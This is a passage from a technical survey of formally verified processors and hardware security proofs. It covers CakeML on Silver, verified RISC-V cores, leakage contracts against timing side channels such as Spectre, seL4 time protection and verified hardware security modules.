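The CLI stack had already joined hardware and software proofs, but one of its main architects called its programming languages "too simple to be of practical use". The languages had no input or output, and the stack could not run its own compilers. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues went much further in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They designed a processor called Silver and joined its proof to that of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family.

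One of their programs counts the words in a text. They first define the number of words mathematically and prove that the CakeML program prints that number. Running the compiler inside the proof assistant HOL4 then produces machine code and a theorem that the code behaves as the program does. The processor's theorem guarantees that for any number of instructions k there is a number of clock cycles m such that the circuit after m cycles matches the ISA after k instructions. The two numbers differ because each instruction takes several cycles and the circuit sometimes waits for memory.

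Together, these results form a single theorem. If the code and a text are in memory at the start, and the memory and other devices behave as the model assumes, the circuit eventually halts with the right number as its output. The only exception is that it may stop early with partial output if it runs out of memory. The same method works for a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself.

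The hardware half of the theorem is about Verilog, the language from which SystemVerilog developed. Lööw and colleagues wrote Silver as a function in HOL4 and used a tool to translate it into Verilog. Each time the tool runs, it also produces a proof that the Verilog behaves like the function. An earlier German project, Verisoft, built a far more sophisticated processor called VAMP, with a pipeline and out-of-order execution, but its translation program had not been proved correct.

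Joining the proofs also exposed unnoticed mistakes in both halves. For example, CakeML's main theorem had included contradictory assumptions about how addresses are aligned in memory. The theorem was true, but it applied to no machine because none could satisfy those assumptions. The mistake was easy to correct, but it was found only when someone tried to prove that a particular machine met the assumptions.

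Another mistake appeared when programs failed at startup on the real board because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The theorem had not ruled this out because it allowed a program to stop early for lack of memory, and the compiler's startup checks used that exception whenever anything looked wrong. The researchers changed the checks so that they no longer stop the program.

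The trusted base is small compared with that of an ordinary computer, though longer than the phrase "verified stack" might suggest:

- HOL4's proof checker and the definition of what the program should do
- the formal model of Verilog, and the code that prints the design as text
- Xilinx's Vivado software, which turns Verilog into a configuration for an FPGA
- the FPGA itself and the board's memory
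- handwritten Verilog that connects Silver to the board
- a Python script, on an Arm processor running Linux, that loads the program and displays its output

Lööw and colleagues chose the last item for convenience and explain how to replace it with something simpler.

Silver takes about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. It has no pipeline, the part of a processor that the flushing method was invented to handle. Its design therefore stays close to the ISA, which made the proof easier. Silver also has its own small ISA, so it cannot run software compiled for RISC-V or Arm.

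### The light-bulb controller

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) object to several of these simplifications. They complain that earlier projects invented new instruction sets, limited how programs could interact with the outside world and used unrealistic input and output. A program on Silver, for instance, has all its input in memory before it starts.

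One such system is a controller that switches a lamp on or off when it receives a command over a network. The application, device drivers, compiler and a pipelined RISC-V processor written in Kami are all part of one mathematical object in Rocq. The theorem describes which sequences of messages the processor may exchange with its devices. The drivers have to handle malformed packets and wait for the network controller and the lamp, which are real devices with their own timing.

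The team first built the system from ordinary parts, then separately replaced the hardware and the software with versions written in Rocq (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*). Each new half worked with the ordinary version of the other, which is good evidence that the team's formal RISC-V specification describes the real ISA. The theorem joining the two halves could not have provided that evidence, because it would not reveal a mistake that both halves share.

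The trusted base contains Rocq's checker, the description of permitted messages, the mathematical meaning of Kami, and the tools that turn Kami into hardware. Those tools include the unproven Bluespec compiler, so this theorem covers less of the path from design to silicon than Silver's does. The theorem also covers only finite sequences of messages, so it rules out a controller that does something forbidden but not one that stops responding.

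Switching a lamp is a simple task, and the group has since moved on to security software. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) present a verified server in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*. They suggest judging such projects partly by "stack height", the number of layers that one proof covers, and partly by how little tool code a reader has to trust.

### heRVé and Guru

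Two current projects aim at security features that a small operating system could use. *heRVé* extends a simple four-stage RISC-V core from the Kôika project. Its main proofs concern a shadow stack, a defence against a common attack that overwrites a program's return address. When a program calls a function, it stores the return address, where it will resume afterwards, in ordinary memory. The processor keeps a second copy that the program cannot reach, compares the two when the function ends, and raises an exception if they differ.

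An earlier version of these proofs took about 1,200 handwritten lines in Rocq, and changes to the processor easily broke them. The new version calculates a formula for the value of every register after one clock cycle. It then uses Z3, the automatic solver that the seL4 team also uses for its binary proof, to search for a state in which the assumptions hold and the desired property fails. If no such state exists, the property is proved. The proof about overflowing the shadow stack now takes 1.9 seconds instead of 150, but the one about mismatched addresses takes 205 seconds instead of 190. More importantly, nobody had to rewrite a proof when the processor gained new features.

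This convenience reduces the certainty that makes a proof assistant attractive, because Rocq does not check Z3's answers and Z3 therefore becomes part of the trusted base. The formula for one cycle also has more than 60,000 variables, since Kôika has no modules to divide it up.

The new features are a privileged mode, a less privileged user mode, exceptions, timer interrupts and memory-protection registers like those in Ibex. With these, heRVé can run Zephyr, a small real-time operating system, though so far only with very simple example programs. In a test, one of these programs tried to read the timer from user mode, and the memory protection blocked it. The shadow stack is the only part of heRVé with a proof so far. The developers still want to prove that the memory protection works in general and that the core follows the RISC-V ISA.

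Guru is another language in Rocq, created by Vijayaraghavan, a Google engineer who also worked on Kami. A clock cycle in Guru consists of several steps in a fixed order. If the designer describes one stage writing a register and another stage reading it as two separate steps, Guru generates the forwarding between them, so the designer cannot forget it as in the example above.

Vijayaraghavan is using Guru for CHERIoT, the architecture of the CHERIoT-Ibex core that the Oxford group verified. In 2025 the ISA specification was finished, and a core similar to Ibex, with at least three pipeline stages, was in progress. The plan is to prove that the core follows the specification, that CHERIoT's operating system is correct on top of it, and that no user program, however buggy or malicious, can then harm other programs.

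Writing the specification for the operating system has already been useful. Certain operations, such as switching between threads, have to happen as if in a single step. The system turns off interrupts to ensure this, but Vijayaraghavan points out that it sometimes does so unnecessarily and sometimes fails to do so when it should.

CHERIoT may therefore become the best comparison of the two approaches. The Oxford group's core proof is finished but not yet fully connected to proofs about software. Guru is meant to provide that link, for a core that was still unfinished in 2025.

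### The price

| Processor | ISA | What the proof covers | First unproved step below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM9001 | its own, 32-bit | netlist follows the ISA | manufacture |
| Silver | its own, 32-bit | Verilog follows the ISA, joined to a compiler and programs | printing the Verilog, then FPGA tools |
| Light-bulb controller | 32-bit RISC-V | Kami design, compiler, drivers and application together | translation through Bluespec |
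| heRVé | 32-bit RISC-V, basic instructions only | shadow stack | FPGA tools |
| Guru core | CHERIoT | in progress in 2025 | not yet relevant |

None of the finished processors has the virtual memory that seL4 needs. heRVé's developers plan to add an MMU and a cache, which would make the proofs considerably harder. heRVé also lacks multiplication and division instructions, but software can emulate them. When the processor meets an instruction it does not have, it raises an exception, and a short routine computes the result. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala warn in *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction* that this is easy to get wrong, because the routine must not disturb anything the interrupted program was using. Omitting instructions to keep the processor proof small can therefore make the software proof larger.

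Chip companies would find Kôika or Guru harder to adopt, because their engineers write SystemVerilog, as do the suppliers of the memories, interconnects and peripherals that surround a core. A team that switches has to train its engineers, give up familiar debugging tools, and still hand over generated SystemVerilog. That code has to be readable, because the engineers who lay out the chip will need to trace problems back through it.

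Hunt's line of work reached industry by the opposite route. *Verification of the VIA (Centaur) Nano Microprocessor using the ACL2 Theorem-Proving System* (Hunt, 2010) describes how the chip maker Centaur regularly translated its existing Verilog into a formally defined language and then proved properties of the translation, which let the designers keep working as before.

Starting inside a proof assistant makes the most sense when there is no existing core to preserve and the software is small. A guarantee processor that counts an accelerator's operations and checks signatures on updates fits this description fairly well. It could use a small instruction set, and the proofs of its few programs could be connected to the processor's own proof. However, it would need to be much faster than Silver.

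## Timing leaks and the choice of what to prove

Most finished processor proofs establish functional correctness, which does not cover how long each instruction takes. People who want a proved processor disagree about whether this is enough. Researchers who study side channels consider it too weak, because some of the most damaging processor flaws were in chips that computed the right results.

### Spectre and Meltdown

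In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that affected most computers then in use. Both exploit transient instructions, which a processor executes early and later discards.

A short program in Reineke's *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (October 2026) shows how Spectre works. The program checks that a requested position lies inside an array A, reads the value there, and uses that value to choose an entry to read in a table B. Suppose A has 16 entries and an attacker requests entry 1,000, where the memory holds a secret number, 83. The array's length is slow to arrive from memory, so the processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the 83, then entry 83 of B. When the length arrives and the check fails, the processor discards both values, but entry 83 of B stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of every entry of B and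 finds that entry 83 is the fastest.

Meltdown exploits a late permission check. When a program tries to read kernel memory, a vulnerable processor passes the forbidden value to the next instructions before it raises the exception, and these instructions leave the same kind of trace in the cache.

A processor can have both flaws and still refine its ISA, because its registers and memory end up with the values the ISA specifies. Patching such leaks one at a time has worked badly. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) recall in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* that Intel responded to the Foreshadow attack by emptying the innermost data cache whenever the processor switched between programs. Later attacks took secrets from smaller buffers next to that cache.

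### A correct multiplier that leaks

A processor can leak secrets through timing even without speculative execution. Suppose a multiplier takes 2 cycles if either operand is zero and 12 cycles otherwise. A program stores a secret key as the numbers 1, 0, 0 and 1 and multiplies each by 7. The results, 7, 0, 0 and 7, are correct, but the multiplications take 12, 2, 2 and 12 cycles. Anyone who can time each multiplication learns the whole key. Anyone who sees only the total of 28 cycles still learns that two of the four numbers are zero. A proof of functional correctness would not rule out this leak, because it covers only the products and not the number of cycles.

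Even verified software can have this problem. *Granite* mentions HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, which assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, although it doesn't on some Arm and 32-bit x86 processors.

One remedy is to put timing into the specification and prove refinement as before, but such a specification can be too strict or too loose. Fixing every multiplication at 12 cycles would prevent the leak, but every future processor would have to be designed to match. Allowing anything from 2 to 12 cycles would not catch the leak. Refinement only requires the specification to allow each behaviour, so a processor could still take 2 or 12 cycles depending on a secret, just as the memory manager in the earlier example could choose free blocks according to a password.

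Interrupts cause the same problem. An ISA usually doesn't specify exactly which instruction an interrupt must follow. A core could therefore take an interrupt immediately when a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later when the bit is 0, which would reveal the bit without violating the ISA.

The seL4 team avoided this problem by removing every visible free choice from the kernel's specification. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains that this cannot work for timing, because manufacturers deliberately leave details such as how cache entries are replaced unspecified so that they can improve them later. A useful property has to let designers choose any timing that does not depend on secrets.

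### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract adds to the ISA a list of what each instruction may reveal through timing. For the multiplier above, the contract would list whether either operand is zero, but it does not have to include the cycle counts of 2 and 12. The best-known contract matches constant-time programming, a discipline for cryptographic code. This contract allows timing to depend on branch outcomes, memory addresses, and the operands of instructions whose duration varies.

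The condition that a processor must meet is a form of noninterference. Let P be a program with its public data, and let s and t be two possible values of the secret. Let Contract(P, s) be the sequence of everything the contract allows the run to reveal, and let Chip(P, s) be what an attacker observes in each clock cycle. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every P, s and t,

if Contract(P, s) = Contract(P, t), then Chip(P, s) = Chip(P, t).

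If the first number of the key changes from 1 to 5, the contract's sequence stays the same because neither number is zero, so the multiplier must take equally long in both runs. If the number changes from 1 to 0, the sequences differ, and the condition allows the timing to differ too. Programmers have to ensure that secrets never affect the sequence, and the processor's designers have to ensure that only the sequence affects the timing. Reineke points out that hardware alone cannot prevent every timing leak, because a program that waits one second or a hundred depending on a secret leaks it on any reasonable processor.

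The Spectre program shows a violation of the contract. Under the ISA's rules, the program stops at the failed check, so the contract's sequence is the same whatever number is stored at position 1,000. But the number changes the state of the cache, and so changes the time taken by any later access that depends on that state.

A contract is sound for a processor if it captures every leak, but a sound contract can still be useless. Almost any processor satisfies a contract that reveals every operand of every instruction, yet under that contract no program could safely compute on a secret. Reineke gives the example of a divider that takes 32 cycles unless the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that reveals the whole divisor is sound, and so is one that reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, which allows more programs.

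Chip companies have begun to make promises of this kind. Arm and Intel each offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time regardless of their data, and the RISC-V extensions Zkt and Zvkt promise this at all times. None of these promises rules out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke lists translating the promises precisely into contracts as an open problem. Outsiders cannot prove that a closed chip meets a contract, but they can test it by running pairs of inputs that the contract treats as equal and looking for a difference. Revizor, a tool that does this, found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

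### LeaVe and the decoupling theorem

Checking the condition directly involves four machines, because the ISA and the processor each have to run with both secrets. In 2023, Wang, Mohr and colleagues showed how to drop the two ISA machines in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*. If a core is functionally correct, the instructions it completes are exactly those the ISA would execute, so a tool can work out the contract's sequence from the core itself. Their decoupling theorem states that, for such a core, this simpler check is equivalent to the original condition. It reduced the checking time for one two-stage core from 33.5 hours to 98 minutes.

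The tool LeaVe compares two copies of the core, starting with the guess that every register and wire has the same value in both. A solver looks for a case in which all the guesses hold in one cycle but one fails in the next. LeaVe deletes the failed guess and repeats the search until the remaining guesses, if they all hold in one cycle, must also hold in the next. In a core with the multiplier above, LeaVe would soon delete the guess that both copies hold the same product, but it could keep the guess that both multipliers are busy at the same time. If the remaining guesses imply that both copies always complete instructions in the same cycles, the contract holds for runs of any length.

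The results were the first proofs that RTL designs satisfy leakage contracts. They cover three open RISC-V cores in several versions:

| Core | What its timing may reveal | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two and three stages | the instructions executed | 7 and 11 minutes |
| Sodor, a two-stage teaching core | the instructions and the outcomes of branches | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default "small" version | the instructions and the outcomes of branches | 119 minutes |
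| Ibex with a slower multiplier | as above, plus the operands of multiplications | 111 minutes |
| Ibex with a one-line cache added | the instructions, the outcomes of branches and memory addresses | 140 minutes |

LeaVe also revealed an unexpected reason why Sodor and Ibex need the extra entry for branches. A branch can target the next instruction, so the program continues at the same place whether or not the branch is taken. Both cores predict that branches will not be taken and refill the pipeline when one is, so the timing reveals the result of the comparison even when it has no other effect.

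The proofs depend on many restrictions. For Ibex, Wang and colleagues assumed that every memory access was aligned to a multiple of four bytes. They excluded compressed instructions, ordinary division and several system instructions. For the slower multiplier, they allowed only operands below four. They also assumed that an attacker sees only when instructions complete.

Ibex has both a correctness proof and a contract proof, so the decoupling theorem could in principle join them, but the two proofs cover different instructions and settings. Stella Lau, Andres Erbsen and Adam Chlipala, who developed Granite, know of nobody who has combined two such separate proofs into one theorem. They expect it to be hard because correctness proofs often match a pipeline to its ISA by flushing the pipeline, while the decoupling theorem needs strict equality.

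### Letting a tool write the contract

With LeaVe, a person must propose the contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, the same group's tool for automating this step. The user supplies a list of possible leaks, such as "the divisor is zero" or "the branch is taken". LeaSyn simulates thousands of pairs of short programs, notes which pairs differ in timing, and picks the entries that explain these differences while flagging as few pairs with identical timing as possible. A model checker then searches for a leak that the chosen entries miss. If it finds one, LeaSyn adds the example to its tests and chooses again. Finally, LeaVe tries to prove that the contract holds for runs of any length.

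LeaSyn produced contracts, with proofs, for six versions of DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, each in less than 48 hours. The earlier handmade contract for Ibex overstated the leakage. An attacker could tell apart only 77% of the pairs of runs of the same program that the handmade contract classed as distinguishable, compared with practically 100% for LeaSyn's contract.

The new Ibex contract also lists leaks that the first proof could not have found. Ibex's timing reveals whether a divisor is zero and whether a memory access is aligned, and Wang and colleagues had excluded both in 2023. A proof's assumptions can therefore hide real leaks, so anyone who relies on the proof has to read its assumptions as carefully as the contract.

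LeaSyn can describe a leak precisely only if the menu has an entry for it. For example, the Ibex version with a one-line cache reveals only whether two accesses in a row use the same address. The menu had no entry for this, so LeaSyn had to treat every address that a program loads as leaked. LeaSyn also cannot describe leaks from discarded instructions, so it is not yet suited to processors that are vulnerable to Spectre.

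### Out-of-order cores

Unique program execution checking (UPEC), an older method, was designed to detect Spectre-like attacks. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that UPEC also compares two copies of a design that are identical except for the secret. The check covers only a few clock cycles, but it starts from an arbitrary state, so it accounts for every possible history. If the secret reaches only an internal buffer, the tool gives a warning, and an engineer has to work out whether the secret can travel further. If the secret reaches something the attacker's program can observe, the design leaks.

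*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) applied the method to the in-order Rocket core. The method detected the vulnerabilities in the versions tested and showed that the original design's memory protection did not follow the ISA. *VeriCHERI* (2024) adapts the method to processors with CHERI's hardware capabilities and includes a check for leaks like Meltdown.

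The method has also produced proofs for BOOM, a full out-of-order core. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) proves that the time BOOM takes for basic arithmetic and multiplication does not depend on the data. Some of these proofs took more than 20 hours until the researchers treated the integer and floating-point pipelines separately. *Okapi* (2023) adds a defence against speculative reads outside a program's permitted memory, and the proof for the modified BOOM ran in 41 minutes. That proof holds for programs that never access the protected memory when their instructions run strictly in order.

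Tan and colleagues argue that an earlier UPEC proof for BOOM was feasible because the defence was so restrictive. Loads had to wait until the processor resolved every earlier branch, so the secret never entered the core. Faster defences let secrets in but stop them from affecting anything visible, which is much harder to prove. The user also had to name the cause of the speculation in advance, and the prototype considered only wrongly predicted branches.

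An alternative, contract shadow logic, applies the decoupling idea to out-of-order cores. It is a small extra circuit that monitors which instructions the core completes, derives the contract's sequence from them, and pauses one copy of the core when the two copies fall out of step. It does not affect the design's behaviour, and engineers remove it before manufacture. For BOOM, which has 136,000 lines of Verilog, the shadow logic took 240 lines and about eight hours of work.

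On BOOM, the method found an attack in two hours without any hint about where to look. A program loads a secret from a misaligned address, and the next instruction uses the secret as an address before the resulting exception takes effect. When Tan and colleagues excluded misaligned addresses, the tool found another attack, which used illegal memory accesses. Under the constant-time contract, it also found one that used a wrongly predicted branch. After they excluded these as well, the tool ran for 24 hours without an answer.

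Complete proofs were possible only for much smaller designs. The largest out-of-order core that Tan and colleagues proved secure was their own toy processor, with four kinds of instruction and room for four unfinished instructions at a time. Real out-of-order cores have room for more than a hundred, and proof time grew exponentially with this number. Proof time also depended on the defence. Under the sandboxing contract, which assumes that programs never load secrets in normal execution, a defence that held back every load until all earlier instructions had finished took 21 minutes to prove secure, while one that held back only the loads that follow a branch took 151 minutes.

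A different approach builds the check into the hardware language. *HyperFlow* describes a complete RISC-V processor written in ChiselFlow, a language in which designers label signals by secrecy and the compiler rejects forbidden information flows, including those through timing. The check is fast and automatic, but Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala object that such compilers also reject some secure designs because they cannot analyze the logic that prevents a secret from affecting observable behavior.

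### Granite

All these model-checking methods assume that the core is functionally correct, which leaves the entire RTL design in the trusted base. They usually exclude interrupts, and their results are hard to connect to proofs about software. Granite, published in July 2026, addresses all three problems by proving correctness and secrecy together in the proof assistant Rocq.

Granite's specification is an ISA model that advances in clock cycles. The prover must supply three functions to settle the choices the model leaves open. The driver determines when the model executes an instruction and when it takes an interrupt. It receives only public information and whatever the contract allows the run to reveal, so its output cannot depend on secrets. The witness fills in values that other circuits must ignore, such as the contents of a data wire when the accompanying signal marks the data as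 invalid. These values may depend on secrets. The leakage transformer predicts everything the attacker will see, using only the same information as the driver.

The theorem is that three such functions exist and that, with them, the specification and the processor produce the same outputs in every cycle. Nobody has to trust the functions, because the proof cannot be completed if they are chosen badly.

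To find the functions, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala run a second copy of the processor, called the shadow core. It executes the same program, but its data memory contains only dummy values such as zeros. When an instruction reaches the point where real data would matter, the shadow core receives the corresponding entry from the contract's sequence. These entries specify whether a branch is taken, which address a load or store uses, whether an operand of a multiplication is zero, and what the program writes to two registers that control interrupts. If the real core multiplies 1 by 7, the shadow core multiplies two fixed nonzero numbers, and both take 12 cycles with the multiplier above. The proof shows that the two cores stay synchronized indefinitely. The shadow core receives no information about secrets beyond what the contract allows, so the real core's timing cannot depend on any such information.

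This rules out Spectre without a condition specific to it. In the earlier example, the real core reads entry 83 of B during its wrong guess, while the shadow core has a zero in place of the secret and reads entry 0. The contract's sequence has no entry for discarded instructions, so nothing corrects the difference. If that difference could affect the visible timing, the two cores would fall out of step and the proof would fail.

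The shadow core must not receive an entry too early, because the real core may still discard the instruction. Granite therefore defines a visibility point for each instruction, after which nothing can cancel that instruction. When the researchers added interrupts, they had to move this point later, because an interrupt can cancel instructions that would otherwise be certain to complete.

### What Granite proved

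The verified processor has four stages. The fetch stage predicts the next instruction. The decode stage reads the registers and waits if an earlier instruction has not yet written to one of them. The execute stage resolves branches and sends work to the multiplier and memory. The writeback stage stores results and handles exceptions and interrupts. Each part has its own small contract and proof. Adding a branch predictor took less than a day and required no change to the specification.

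The researchers discovered a mistake in the contract when they could not complete the proof with the usual constant-time rules for branches, addresses and multiplications. Those rules did not cover writes to the two interrupt registers: mtvec, which holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, and mie, which determines which interrupts it accepts. If a program writes a secret into mtvec, the next interrupt sends the processor to an address that depends on the secret, and an observer can notice where it went. The contract therefore has to treat values written to either register as revealed. An earlier project that proved software constant-time down to RISC-V machine code had missed this, because working with an ISA model alone gives no reason to ask whether these writes leak.

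Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala then applied the processor's proof to real software, an existing C implementation of the cipher Salsa20. They compiled it with an ordinary compiler and treated the key, the message and the nonce (a number used once per message) as secret. An analysis program, which took about two days to write and prove correct, confirmed in less than a second that the machine code keeps these secrets out of the contract's sequence. The combined theorem guarantees that when this code runs on the processor, the signals an attacker can observe in every clock cycle do not depend on the secrets, but it does not cover whether the encryption is correct.

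The theorem covers the machine code and the RTL design together, so readers can believe the secrecy result without trusting the compiler or the leakage contract. For the processor alone, they have to read an ISA specification of about 700 lines. The trusted base also contains Rocq's checker, the definition of what an attacker can observe, models of the memory and the outside world, and a 200-line program that prints the design as SystemVerilog.

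The memory model is the largest gap. It assumes that access time depends on addresses and not on the stored data, and nobody has yet proved this of an actual cache. The processor supports only some RISC-V instructions, runs one thread, and cannot modify its own code. The software analysis doesn't cover interrupt handlers. Free tools can turn the design into a circuit for an FPGA, but the researchers had not yet tested the design as part of a complete chip. The theorem excludes power use and other physical side channels.

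Reineke suggests that designing processors for their contracts from the start may work better than improving the tools that check finished ones, and Granite supports this. But for a small in-order core like Ibex, LeaVe and LeaSyn already produce useful results within days, and a correctness proof plus a short contract may be enough. The disagreement matters most for cores that run Linux, where speculation and caches create most of the leaks and no method yet gives a complete proof of secrecy for an ordinary design.

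### Time protection

A leakage contract helps only if the program that handles the secret follows its rules. A Trojan, a malicious program that already has access to a secret, would deliberately vary its memory accesses to send the secret to a partner. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Protection* that the operating-system kernel should instead prevent programs from affecting one another's timing at all, just as it prevents them from reading one another's memory.

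Their method divides large caches between programs. If a cache stores even-numbered pages of memory in one half and odd-numbered pages in the other, the kernel can give one program only even pages and another only odd ones, so neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The programs would still share the kernel's code, so each gets its own copy of the kernel.

The small caches and predictors inside a core cannot be divided in this way. The kernel has to empty them whenever it switches programs and hide how long this takes. If emptying a cache takes 200 cycles when little has changed and 900 when the program has filled it with new data, the kernel must always wait until, say, 1,000 cycles have passed since it began.

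Buckley and colleagues tested whether separate kernel copies are necessary. A Trojan either made a certain system call or did nothing, and a spy timed the same call. With a shared kernel, the spy learned 9.6 thousandths of a bit from each measurement, which adds up over many attempts. With separate copies, the figure fell to 0.1 thousandths, no more than random noise would produce.

Time protection works even against programs that try to leak, which no leakage contract can do. But it does not help when an outsider times a program's replies over a network, or when a Spectre attack stays inside a single program, such as a web browser that runs code from many sites. A device that signs certificates for strangers needs a leakage contract first, and a machine that runs software from rival owners needs time protection as well.

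### The instruction that commercial chips lack

Ge and colleagues could not close every leak on ordinary hardware. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors Ge's group tested had no instructions for emptying many of the structures inside the core, and sometimes no way to switch them off. None had hardware support for waiting until a fixed time.

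Because the core was open, researchers could add the missing protection. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction, fence.t, that stops earlier execution from affecting the timing of anything that runs after it. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of building it into CVA6. The version that seL4's developers use resets all the core's hidden state and then waits for a set time. It enlarges the chip by 0.4%, takes no longer than emptying the data cache alone, and closed every leak the researchers knew how to measure. The CVA6-based Cheshire platform now also has an outer cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and empty separately.

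### How far the seL4 proof has come

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof of time protection for seL4 was possible if the hardware behaves as the kernel requires. The proof would only have to show that one program never changes any hidden state that a later program can detect, which would not require calculating durations.

Buckley and colleagues formalized this idea in 2023. The exact order in which a processor accesses memory is unknown, so they list every address the kernel might touch while serving a program. If all these addresses lie in that program's part of the cache, the accesses cannot disturb another program's part, whatever their order. They proved that a kernel with such a list, on hardware with suitable instructions, enforces time protection.

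The analysis also exposed a flaw in the earlier design. The kernel had tried to hide its use of shared data by reading all of that data into the cache at each switch, so that the cache would always be in the same state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this without knowledge of the cache's exact replacement rules, which manufacturers seldom publish.

Applying the theorem to seL4 has been much harder. Many of the kernel's existing proofs rely on certain operations changing nothing, but these operations now add addresses to the list, which changes in more than 125 places. In his September 2026 talk, Sison counted more than 685 proofs still broken after the team had repaired others, and the team abandoned the plan. The seL4 Summit (2026) programme mentions results from "a crucial rethink" of how to carry the argument down to the C code, but describes the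 verification as ongoing. In a related student thesis, *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang studies how to show that the C code stays within the same part of memory as the more abstract program above it.

This proof covers programs that share a single core and are not allowed to communicate. Allowing even one-way messages creates new leaks. When program A notifies program B, the kernel writes to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has been doing, so information flows back to A. The team has built one-way communication for Cheshire that is meant to prevent this, but has not yet proved that it does.

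## How much of the chip to prove

Ibex is only one of the 34 kinds of block in OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, so proving Ibex correct would leave most of the chip uncovered. Some researchers therefore build devices small enough to prove completely, including both circuit and software. A mistake anywhere in a device that guards secret keys can expose them, so a proof of the core alone may protect very little. With a complete proof, a buyer can also read a short specification of what the device does instead of studying its design. However, such a device does only one job, and slowly. Anyone who needs Linux, fast networking and several cores has to prove a full system-on-chip or accept that parts remain unproved.

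### The AAMP7G

An early compromise was to prove a single property of an ordinary processor. The avionics company Rockwell Collins designed the AAMP7G to do the work of several separate computers. The processor gives each program a partition, which consists of time slices and areas of memory. During its slices, a program has the processor to itself. A circuit blocks every memory transfer outside the partition's areas, and an interrupt meant for one partition waits for that partition's time slice.

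On most computers a kernel does the partitioning, but the AAMP7G does it in microcode, a layer of very simple instructions inside the processor that control its circuits. Hardin, Smith and Young explain in *A Robust Machine Code Proof Framework for Highly Secure Applications* that ordinary software needs no access to the tables that define the partitions. The company therefore had to show only that the partitioning microcode works and that no other microcode touches the tables.

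Its engineers wrote a security policy, an abstract model of the partitioning and a detailed model of the microcode. They used the proof assistant ACL2 to prove that the abstract model enforces the policy and that the detailed model corresponds to the abstract one. *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* (Wilding, 2006) reports that the detailed model matches the microcode line for line and that the definitions and lemmas fill hundreds of pages. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency (NSA) then compared the detailed model with the microcode by reading both.

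In May 2005 the NSA certified the AAMP7G to process unclassified and top-secret information at the same time. According to the slides *Robust Verification Tools for Improved Secure System Evaluation*, the NSA's requirements for the proof followed the strictest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. The proof was feasible because little of the processor could affect the partitions, but its scope is correspondingly narrow. It assumes that the circuits execute the microcode as modelled, and it does not show that the "add" instruction adds correctly. Rockwell Collins later wrote a model of the full instruction set, about 100,000 lines with its supporting libraries, and validated it by running the processor's acceptance tests on it.

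### Clearing a chip between programs

*Notary* (Athalye, Belay and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different single property, in a device for approving payments and other sensitive transactions. The device shows each transaction on its own screen and signs it only if the user presses a button, so malware on the user's computer cannot approve anything. It runs programs from different suppliers one at a time and resets the chip between them so that a malicious program cannot read or corrupt anything belonging to another.

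A reset signal clears much less than one might expect. The RISC-V specification leaves most of a processor's state undefined after a reset, so a core can obey the ISA and still hold the last program's secrets. Cutting the power is not enough either, because memory cells can keep their contents for several minutes. Notary relies on boot code to clear everything the reset misses. Let s and t be any two states in which a program might leave the chip, and let run stand for executing the boot code for a fixed number of cycles. The researchers proved that

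run(reset(s)) = run(reset(t)).

The next program therefore starts from the same state whatever ran before it, so it cannot learn anything from leftovers, including through timing.

The researchers wrote the boot code with the help of an automatic solver. They began with no code, and the solver returned two states that still differed after the reset. They added instructions to clear the difference and ran the solver again. Repeating this exposed leftover data in the registers, the instruction decoder, the pin controller and the circuit that writes to memory. They cleared that last circuit with a dummy write. The finished code has 58 instructions and takes 3.6 milliseconds.

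Notary has three chips. The proof covers the processor, 128 kilobytes of memory and the peripherals of one chip, and assumes that the 870-line kernel on another is correct.

### Knox

A hardware security module (HSM) stores secrets and uses them only in a few permitted ways, such as signing messages. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022), Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich present Knox, a framework for proving that a complete HSM reveals no more than its specification allows. The attacker in their model controls every input wire and reads every output wire in every clock cycle.

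Their definition compares two boxes. One contains the real circuit with its software and secrets. The other contains the specification and a program called an emulator, which must produce the same signals as the real circuit in every cycle. The emulator has access to the design but not the secrets, and can get information about them only by sending commands to the specification. If nobody can tell the boxes apart from outside, the real circuit's signals reveal nothing beyond the specification's answers. A second condition requires the device to give a well-behaved user the right results.

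Suppose a device checks a PIN digit by digit and stops at the first mistake. If the PIN is 4821, the device takes slightly longer to reject 4900 than 1234, so an attacker can find the digits one at a time. The specification returns only "wrong" for both guesses, so no emulator can reproduce the difference in timing from that output, and the proof fails.

In practice, the emulator runs a second copy of the circuit with dummy data. When the copy is about to produce a result, the emulator gets the real one from the specification and inserts it. Granite's shadow core works similarly, but it receives the information a leakage contract permits instead of the specification's results.

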